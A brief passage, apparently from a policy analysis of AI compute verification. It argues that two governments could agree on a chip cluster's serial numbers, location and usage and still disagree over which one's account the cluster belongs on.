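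None of these tools can determine whether the cluster belongs on H's account or O's. Both governments might submit the same 100,000 serial numbers, accept that every chip is in H, agree on how heavily the chips are used, and still disagree about which account is right.
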